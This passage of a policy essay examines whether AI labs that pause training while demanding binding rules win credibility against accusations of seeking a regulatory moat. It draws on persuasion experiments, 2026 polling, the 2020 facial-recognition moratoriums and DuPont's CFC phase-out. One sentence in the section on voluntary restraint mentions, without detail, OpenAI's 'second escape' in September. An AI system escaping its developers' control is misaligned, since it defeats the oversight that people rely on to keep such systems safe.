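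It doesn't drop to zero. People who go from "this law would help Anthropic" to "so Amodei doesn't believe what he says" have discounted too much, unless they have some other reason to think that the two motives exclude each other. (The earlier example of sincere and protection-seeking labs did assume that, for simplicity.)

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students were told that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, and others that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Students found the speech more persuasive and the candidate less biased when his background or audience gave him a reason to say the opposite. A Lumen Learning textbook describes the converse case, in which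 jurors discount an expert witness because one side's lawyers are paying.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener might suspect. With knowledge bias, the speaker honestly reports a view that their background has made one-sided. With reporting bias, the speaker knows better but slants the message to suit their audience or their interests. Critics who call Amodei a doomer suspect knowledge bias, while those who accuse him of hype suspect reporting bias. A costly pause is good evidence only against reporting bias, because a lab with a sincere but mistaken fear would pause too.

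The experiment also helps explain why the same testimony impressed some people in 2023 and alarmed others. Altman seemed to be arguing against his own interest to Senator Durbin, who expected large companies to oppose regulation, but in his own interest to Techdirt, which expected them to welcome it once they feared newcomers. A lab therefore can't count on gaining credibility just by asking for rules that bind it. To surprise someone who already believes the moat accusation, it would have to ask for something a company seeking a moat wouldn't want, such as more exposure to lawsuits, which Amodei requested in November.

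This is a fairly weak basis for predictions about Washington. The students were judging an unfamiliar candidate in an invented local dispute, and they had not spent months hearing claims about the candidate's real motives.

### Whether to admit the benefit

Forehand and Grier (2003) studied companies that support good causes, for example by sponsoring events or donating part of each sale. Coppock (2003), summarising the study in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reported that a company benefiting from its good works may do best "to come right out and say so".

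Their experiment varied how obvious the company's benefit was and which motive the company stated. People rated the company lowest when the benefit was obvious and the company claimed to be acting purely for the public. Ratings fell less when the company admitted the benefit, probably because people mind being misled more than they mind a company benefiting from a good cause. Scepticism also lowered ratings most when people thought about the company's motives before rating it, as Sacks invites readers to do in his posts.

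Anthropic's possible benefit from regulation is very obvious because Sacks keeps pointing it out. Amodei's claim that the company's proposals would help smaller competitors, even if accurate, puts Anthropic close to the position that did worst in the experiment.

A lab that took the advice might say: "The paperwork would cost us very little, but it would cost the next challenger a larger share of its revenue. An equal waiting period for everyone would tend to keep us ahead. We think the danger justifies the law anyway, and these changes would reduce our advantage." People should find this admission more credible than a denial because the lab would be arguing, in a small way, against its own interest.

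There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well for a lab as for a shop. The extra sales a shop gains by giving part of its takings to charity don't hurt its customers. A moat helps a lab at the expense of its competitors and, if prices rise, its customers. A lab that admitted the benefit might persuade people both that it was honest and that the law was a bad idea. Of the three claims in the accusation, the admission would help the lab answer the one about its motive but would concede the one about the law's effect.

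Forehand and Grier also measured what people thought of the company, not whether they supported a law. Lawmakers arguably need to know how a lab would benefit either way, and they will hear it from Sacks if the lab leaves it out. The choice is harder for a lab whose benefit nobody has noticed, because admitting it could create the suspicion the lab wanted to remove.

### Advocates who go first

Acting on a belief before recommending it might be more convincing than any statement about motives. Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign called Solarize CT promoted solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns with 1.4 million residents. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador", and about two-thirds of the ambassadors didn't install panels through the campaign themselves. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues found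 that ambassadors who did install panels recruited 38% more residents than those who didn't.

The ambassadors who installed panels may simply have been keener, or lived in towns with better installers, so the researchers used differences in the ambassadors' roofs to estimate the effect of the panels themselves. A shaded roof makes an ambassador much less likely to install panels but shouldn't make them less enthusiastic. Using only the differences in installation that roofs could explain, the researchers estimated that an ambassador's own panels led to about 27 extra installations per town, compared with 19 in the simpler analysis. Both estimates are imprecise, as expected with 56 towns, and the 27 could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 45.

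The study is based on a theory of "credibility-enhancing displays". Someone who eats a wild mushroom gives you better evidence that they believe it's safe than someone who only says so, because a person who thought it was poisonous would have a strong reason not to eat it. A display is therefore convincing to the extent that it would harm the interests of someone who didn't hold the belief.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested this in three online experiments. People read about an ambassador and said how likely they were to follow the ambassador's advice. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

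| Participants | What differed between groups | Effect on willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Whether the ambassador had installed panels | 0.75 |
| 399 | Whether the ambassador had installed panels, when people also knew his private opinion | 0.25 |
| The same 399 | Whether his private opinion of solar panels was favourable | 1.86 |
| 1,206 | Whether an advocate practised what they preached, for four less popular behaviours | 0.33 |

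The four behaviours in the last row included buying only used goods and replacing a grass lawn with something more sustainable. They are probably a better guide to pausing than solar panels are, because pausing is also rare and many people in the industry don't think a lab ought to do it.

The experiment with 399 people is the most useful one for labs. Participants imagined overhearing the ambassador say in confidence what he thought of solar power. Once they knew that, whether he had installed panels himself mattered much less. They were far more willing to follow an ambassador who privately believed in solar power but hadn't installed it (4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7) than one who had installed it but privately thought it was no good (2.46). The researchers took this as evidence that people were using his behaviour to work out what he believed, which an overheard remark showed more clearly,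 and weren't mainly punishing hypocrisy.

By the same logic, a pause should help a lab most when outsiders have no other way to find out what its leaders think. Leaked messages, departing employees and embedded evaluators could easily outweigh it. A rumour could too, such as Gavin Baker's second-hand story about Amodei, which resembled the overheard remark.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) ran two online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher who advised them to save energy, and varied the researcher's own carbon footprint. A large footprint made the researcher much less credible and made people less willing to follow the advice, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

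Their follow-up, published in 2019, is closer to a lab's situation because the communicator also advocated public policies. A large carbon footprint reduced support for those policies too. Communicators regained much of their lost credibility if they had since cut their emissions. An AI company that raced for years and then paused might regain credibility in the same way, though a six-week pause may be too short.

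However, a climate scientist who gives up flying and calls for a fuel tax doesn't gain market share. The solar ambassadors had a little more to gain. Solarize used group pricing, so an ambassador who had signed up may have benefited when neighbours did, though the neighbours would have shared the discount. None of these advocates was asking for a law that would burden a competitor.

### When the advocate is a company

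Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, came closest to testing a paired pause. They told some participants, but not others, about Coca-Cola's voluntary pledges to reduce plastic waste. They also told some that Coca-Cola supported a bottle bill, a law under which customers pay a deposit and get it back when they return the bottle. Others heard that the company opposed the bill, and the rest heard nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the experiment didn't require deceiving participants.

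Coca-Cola's position on the bill did not persuade people meaningfully more when they knew about the company's pledges, which is evidence against the idea that acting first makes a company more persuasive. The pledges did make Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but people who thought better of the company were no more willing to take its side on the bill.

This suggests that a lab that pauses in the hope of winning votes for a law could improve its reputation without improving the law's chances of passing.

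The study may have been too small to settle the question, though. Kim and colleagues had just over 2,800 participants across two studies, and the other study's sample was much larger, so the six Coca-Cola groups probably had fewer than 250 people each. With groups of that size, a simple analysis would miss an increase in persuasiveness of a quarter of a standard deviation about half the time. It could have missed an effect like the 0.33 that the solar researchers found for less popular behaviours, but probably not one like the 0.75 for solar panels.

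A plastic pledge is also a much weaker sign of sincerity than a pause. Coca-Cola kept selling drinks in plastic bottles, and a company with no interest in the environment might well have made the same promises. The result is more relevant to a lab that publishes a list of safety commitments than to one that stops training. The comparison is closer if a pause requires about as little sacrifice as a pledge.

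### Voluntary restraint and support for a law

A lab that pauses without demanding binding rules avoids most of the suspicion, but it may make a law less likely. The main evidence for that second effect comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

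If that last finding carries over to AI, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 should have reduced support for a law less than an industry-wide programme would have, because OpenAI paused alone. The White House accord of 29 September is closer to such a programme, because most of the leading American labs signed it and it bound none of them. Safety advocates would then have more reason to worry about the accord than about any single lab's decision to pause quietly.

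Kim and colleagues doubted that the effect on the public was large, so they designed their second study to make it as likely as possible to appear. They chose the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the biggest drop in support, a class of insecticides that harm bees, about which few people have firm opinions. The researchers described Walmart's real efforts to limit the chemicals and added praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They also gave every participant arguments against regulation, so that people who wanted to oppose it would feel free to.

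Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups, and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after. They consider even this increase too small to matter much in practice.

Two opposing reactions to Walmart's efforts seem to have nearly cancelled out. People who read about the efforts thought the company was less likely to fight a law, and people who thought so tended to support one. But those who read about them also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought that tended to see less need for a law. A lab that pauses and openly asks for rules ought to strengthen the first reaction, since people don't have to guess whether it would fight them, as they do when a lab pauses and says nothing. A successful pause may also encourage the belief that the problem is already being fixed. OpenAI's second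 escape in September presumably weakened that belief.

The researchers also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme. They found no drop in support across the whole sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among people who had understood and remembered the description.

*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) supports the same conclusion, although it concerns individuals instead of companies. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer didn't reduce their support for the law, as measured by political donations and voting intentions. If anything, it slightly increased their support, and a British replication gave similar results.

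So asking for nothing seems to do little harm where ordinary voters are concerned. But Kim and colleagues didn't test activists or officials, who matter more for an AI bill that most voters will never read about. The earlier finding that voluntary programmes make officials less keen on strict rules still stands, and it would lead us to expect arguments like Sacks's that the labs should slow down by themselves.

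### What Americans think of AI companies

Many polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not whether they believe an executive who expresses worry is sincere. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes somewhat closer because it asked about trust. It found that 24% of American adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 45% had none.

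Even so, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 86% supported the standards, at least 60% of Americans must hold both views. For most people, support for rules doesn't depend on trusting the executives who ask for them. It may come from distrust, because somebody who trusted the labs completely would have less reason to want independent standards. Labs may therefore be wrong to worry that suspicion of their motives will reduce public support for a law.

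Trust is only a rough measure of sincerity, because someone could think that Amodei is honestly frightened and still not trust him to run a powerful company. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to let Americans discuss the subject in their own words, 32% raised corporate responsibility, a theme that included AI developers' profit motives and openness with the public. This shows that people are thinking about motives, but not how many believe the warnings are false.

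Quinnipiac University also asked about standards in general, without naming a company that wanted them or mentioning a possible effect on start-ups. Mentioning that effect could change some answers. In a nationally representative survey on climate policy, political scientists told some people that large companies adapt to regulation easily while small ones struggle. Among people who heard this, those who disliked large corporations were more likely to oppose climate action. Sacks's point about fixed costs could have a similar effect, even on people who don't think Amodei was lying. A generous exemption for small companies would counter that point better than a pause would.

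### An experiment on the paired pause

None of these experiments directly tests a pause paired with a demand for binding rules. The Coca-Cola study has the right structure, but the company's sacrifice is of a different kind from a pause. The solar studies involve a real sacrifice but no law.

A direct test could have four groups read about the same AI lab and the same proposed law. In one version the lab would neither pause nor comment on the law, and in the other three it would pause, call for the law, or do both. People would then say how far they supported the law. They would also rate separately whether the lab was really worried, whether it wanted protection from competitors, and whether the law would protect it, because a single question about trust would mix these up.

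Comparing the group that read about both the pause and the demand to the group that read only about the demand would show whether pausing first makes a lab more believable. Comparing it to the group that read only about the pause would show how much the demand reduces the lab's credibility.

The study would need about 770 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, if the effects were as small as the one Kim and colleagues found for Walmart (about a seventh of a standard deviation). Testing whether a pause makes the *demand* more persuasive means comparing two differences, which would take about 1,540 people per group, or some 6,200 altogether.

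The same participants could help answer several other questions at little extra cost. The researchers could randomly vary whether the pause lasted two weeks or six months, whether it followed an accident, and whether the lab admitted that the law would help it. Half of the participants could read an accusation of regulatory capture before answering, since the labs' real audiences have usually read one. Some could read about an invented company and others about Anthropic or OpenAI, which would help separate the effect of the demand from people's existing opinion of the company making it.

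Researchers should also run a version with legislators and their staff, as Malhotra and colleagues did with government officials. Legislators and staff are hard to recruit, and a study with 100 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. But a lab that pauses to win a law hopes for a fairly large effect on a small number of people, so even a study of that size would be worth doing.

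## Earlier companies that stopped and asked for a law

Companies in other industries have stopped selling a product and supported rules for everyone who sells it. Three technology companies did roughly this with facial recognition in June 2020. The chemical company DuPont did it in the 1980s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer.

### Three companies in four days

Facial recognition software searches a database for a match to a picture of a face. American police mostly use it to identify people in photographs. In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. During the protests that followed, critics pointed out that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people.

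IBM (2020) acted first, telling five members of Congress in a letter on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. It wanted a "national dialogue" about whether and how the police should use the technology, and it wanted tests for bias to be audited and reported on, but it didn't ask for a law on the subject.

On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition. It hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Organisations looking for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using Rekognition.

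Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He added that the company wasn't supplying any to police at the time.

| Company | What it stopped | What it asked for | What it stood to lose |
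|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose software to anyone | A national dialogue and audited bias tests | Reportedly little or no revenue |
| Amazon | Police use, for one year | "Appropriate rules" from Congress | Its police customers |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police, until a national law | A law grounded in human rights | Possible future police customers |

None of these companies gave up much. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) quoted Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying they were "not very significant players" in the facial recognition market. He thought leaving would be much harder for the specialist companies, because facial recognition was their "bread and butter".

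The promises also had gaps. The American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell its system to federal law enforcement. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* (2020), neither Microsoft nor Amazon had confirmed that its commitment covered agencies such as the FBI.

Microsoft wanted a law long before it stopped anything. In *Facial recognition*, published in December 2018, the company warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success, and it wanted the law to set a minimum standard for everyone. The AI labs now make much the same argument for common rules.

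Microsoft promised in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to the police until Congress acted, while Anthropic tied the end of its November 2026 pause to its own progress on safety. A condition like Microsoft's puts some pressure on legislators, but it also gives the company a reason to want a law quickly, even a weak one, because the law would let it sell to the police.

### What the critics suspected

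Some critics accused the companies of seeking publicity, including the digital rights group Fight for the Future in *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition “moratorium” is a public relations stunt* (2020). Executives at several smaller vendors told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. One of them, Ayonix head Sadi Vural, also thought the three companies were acknowledging that their algorithms worked poorly on different skin colours, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. In 2026, people similarly wondered whether OpenAI was using its pause to hide a failed training run.

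Civil liberties groups were more worried that the companies wanted a weak law. Fight for the Future predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its software and then lobby for rules that reassured the public and let the company keep making money. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, said companies could "undoubtedly make more money with reformed face recognition than banned face recognition" (CNN's *Tech companies push for nationwide facial recognition law* (2020)).

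The critics had evidence for this from Washington state, where Microsoft had opposed a bill that would have banned facial recognition until certain requirements were met. It backed an alternative that allowed police use with safeguards, which the governor signed in March 2020. Microsoft acknowledged in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020) that one of the lead sponsors, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for the company. Quartz found nearly identical wording in bills in four other states where Microsoft was also lobbying. The ACLU (2020) responded to Microsoft's moratorium by telling the company to stop promoting laws that would "legitimize and expand" police use.

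Hardly anyone accused the companies of seeking protection from rivals. The nearest example comes from the hearings on the Washington bill, about three months before the moratoriums. The bill required any vendor selling to a state or local agency to provide an interface for outsiders to test its software for accuracy and bias. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) summarises testimony that this "unfairly disadvantages small developers", because most of them made programs for government use and didn't offer their technology to the public. The report doesn't name the witness, who probably represented the Security Industry Association, the only industry group among the bill's opponents.

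This claim about the rule's effect seems right. Microsoft already sold its software through an interface of this kind, so compliance would have cost it very little, while a small vendor might have had to build one. But the rule addressed a real problem, because customers can't avoid biased software if nobody can test it. The witness suggested instead letting small developers use the tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That would have reduced their disadvantage and kept some outside testing.

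The moat accusation was so rare partly because the companies that stopped didn't lead the market and were leaving police contracts to their smaller rivals.

Critics also tend to judge a proposed law against the one they would prefer. The civil liberties groups wanted a ban, so Microsoft's proposed rules looked lenient to them. Likewise, Sacks found Anthropic's draft bill too broad, while safety advocates found it too weak.

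Inioluwa Raji, who had co-written research on bias in facial recognition, worried that lobbying by the large companies would help the small ones, which is nearly the opposite of a regulatory moat. If the large companies fought strict regulation, Raji told Quartz, "even a smaller company like Clearview AI can have free rein".

### What happened to the moratoriums

Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021, about three weeks before it was due to expire (ACLU, 2021). This is some evidence that Amazon didn't pause just for publicity, since a company that only wanted good headlines could have let the moratorium expire. The evidence is not very strong, because resuming sales to the police would have brought bad headlines.

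Microsoft's promise had no end date. In June 2022 the company also tightened its rules for other customers, requiring new ones to apply for access to its facial recognition services and giving existing ones a year to do so (Microsoft). It stopped offering tools meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, although some of this technology stayed in its products for people with visual impairments, according to Fortune (2022).

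Congress had at least a dozen relevant bills before it in June 2020. Later that month, four Democrats introduced another, to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition for surveillance (Vanian, 2020, *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology*). None of these bills became law, but some cities and states passed their own. The ACLU's *Community Organizations Urge Congress to Halt Government Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021) lists Minneapolis, New Orleans, Virginia and Vermont among the places that had restricted the technology by June 2021. Many of the local laws were bans, which the companies hadn't asked for, and Amazon had spent money fighting one in Portland, Oregon.

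The moratoriums may have had little influence on Congress because they didn't make facial recognition harder to buy. Gartner counted more than 80 vendors of facial recognition or verification worldwide in 2019, and companies including NEC, Cognitec and Clearview AI said they would keep selling to the police. NEC's software was among the most accurate in federal tests, so police departments could switch to it without getting a worse product. Smith had warned that responsible companies might "cede this market" to others (Business Insider).

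A leading AI lab that pauses is harder to replace than the earlier companies were, because only a few companies can build a comparable model. This difference shrinks over a longer period, since those companies are often only months apart.

The evidence of harm also differed, because the argument over frontier AI depends much more on predictions about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers had already measured the errors of facial recognition software, and in 2018 the ACLU found that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Better software could fix many of these errors, but people would still disagree, over privacy and state power, about whether the police should be able to identify anyone in a crowd.

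### DuPont before 1988

DuPont had much more to lose than the facial recognition companies, because it was the world's largest producer of CFCs. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

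DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also lobbied against regulation for years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols anyway, while European governments didn't. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market, and spare capacity at their factories kept prices low for more than a decade.

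British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, partly because it expected stricter American rules otherwise. It also wanted assurances that the treaty wouldn't give European producers an advantage.

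DuPont still wasn't ready to stop. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, quotes the letter. On 15 March an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont announced a complete phase-out on 24 March. Maxwell and Briscoe say the announcement came less than a week after the panel's report, but the dates in their own references are nine days apart. Perhaps the managers decided within the week and announced it later.

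DuPont's announcement did not bring an immediate pause. The company would keep making CFCs until substitutes were available, and at first it gave no timetable (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). It later committed to ending production by about 2000 (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*).

### Science, reputation or profit

DuPont said it had followed the science. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, and Heckert said the company hadn't hesitated once it had hard evidence. A Harvard Business School case study, which Maxwell and Briscoe cite, likewise treated March 1988 as a sharp turning point.

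Maxwell and Briscoe think that the important decision came in 1986 and that profit had a lot to do with it. The two most common CFCs weren't earning much by then. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. But customers wouldn't buy substitutes while CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. In an example with invented prices, the coolant in a $600 refrigerator costs $2 and a substitute costs $20. The manufacturer could pass on the extra $18 fairly easily if every competitor had to pay it too, but would have no reason to pay it voluntarily.

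DuPont also cared about its reputation. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the public credit. The company then used the phase-out as its main example of "corporate environmentalism".

These explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of what DuPont did. Profit helps explain why it was willing to give up CFCs at all, but not why it refused on 4 March and agreed on 24 March, since the prospects for substitutes hadn't changed in those three weeks. The panel's report came out in between, but its timing doesn't prove that concern for the ozone layer changed the managers' minds, because they also knew the report would speed up regulation. The wish for credit better explains why DuPont announced its decision alone, ahead of its rivals, than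 why it made the decision.

Some people suspected that expiring patents were behind the change, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. Government officials and environmentalists praised DuPont, but rivals were less impressed. Mike Harris of the British producer ICI said it had long been clear that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

### A rule that helped DuPont and still reduced the harm

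The treaty favoured the large producers. Maxwell and Briscoe call them its joint winners, and call small producers, especially those in developing countries, its main losers. Developing countries had asked for help in making the substitutes. When governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, they promised money and easier access to the technology but rejected a requirement that companies license it. That protected DuPont and the other leading producers from some new competition.

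But the treaty also worked. By 1997 demand for the two most common CFCs had fallen even faster than DuPont had expected. CFCs that were never made couldn't destroy ozone, whatever DuPont's motives for supporting the limit. A critic could have been right about two of the three claims in the moat accusation, DuPont's commercial motive and the rule's effect on competitors, and still been wrong about the third, that the danger was exaggerated.

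In 1990 Congress also took back part of the advantage. It taxed the windfall profits that producers would make from the restricted supply of CFCs, and it limited some of the substitutes DuPont planned to sell because these also damaged ozone. Electronics companies further undercut DuPont's plan by switching to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. So when a company expects to profit from a useful rule, legislators can change the parts that produce the profit instead of rejecting the rule.

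DuPont's support for regulation had limits too. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (Cry Wolf Project). In October 1991, after scientists found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved its own deadline for CFCs to 1996 (the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)). A company that supports a rule may therefore be a poor judge of how strict the rule can be. If an AI lab asked for a waiting period and later said that 60 days was manageable but 120 was impossible, regulators would have reason to remember this.

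### Where the comparison with DuPont breaks down

DuPont wanted to replace one product with another that it expected to be more profitable. Anthropic has no safer substitute that a law would create a market for, and in November 2026 it delayed its main product rather than a declining one. The motive that Maxwell and Briscoe found therefore doesn't fit Anthropic very well. An AI lab could still profit from slowing its competitors, but the profit would have to come from the kind of model it was asking governments to restrict.

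Other companies could also have replaced DuPont's CFCs if it had stopped alone. One user of the chemicals expected this, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. The treaty reduced this risk by limiting production in many countries at once, whereas the American restrictions on aerosols had shifted production abroad. Anthropic's proposed federal law would bind American labs but not Chinese ones, so it is more like the aerosol restrictions than the treaty.

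The evidence about CFCs was stronger by 1988 than the evidence about catastrophic AI is now. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone and could estimate how much damage a given amount of each chemical would do. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the danger from an AI model. The difference was smaller when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, because scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic hole. The strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible came almost immediately afterwards.

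Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone treaty would be a good model even for climate change. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so replacing them cost each of the millions of buyers little, while a few producers had a lot to gain. A law that slowed frontier AI would cost the leading labs and their investors a lot if it worked as intended, so they would have a strong reason to weaken it later, even if they had asked for it.
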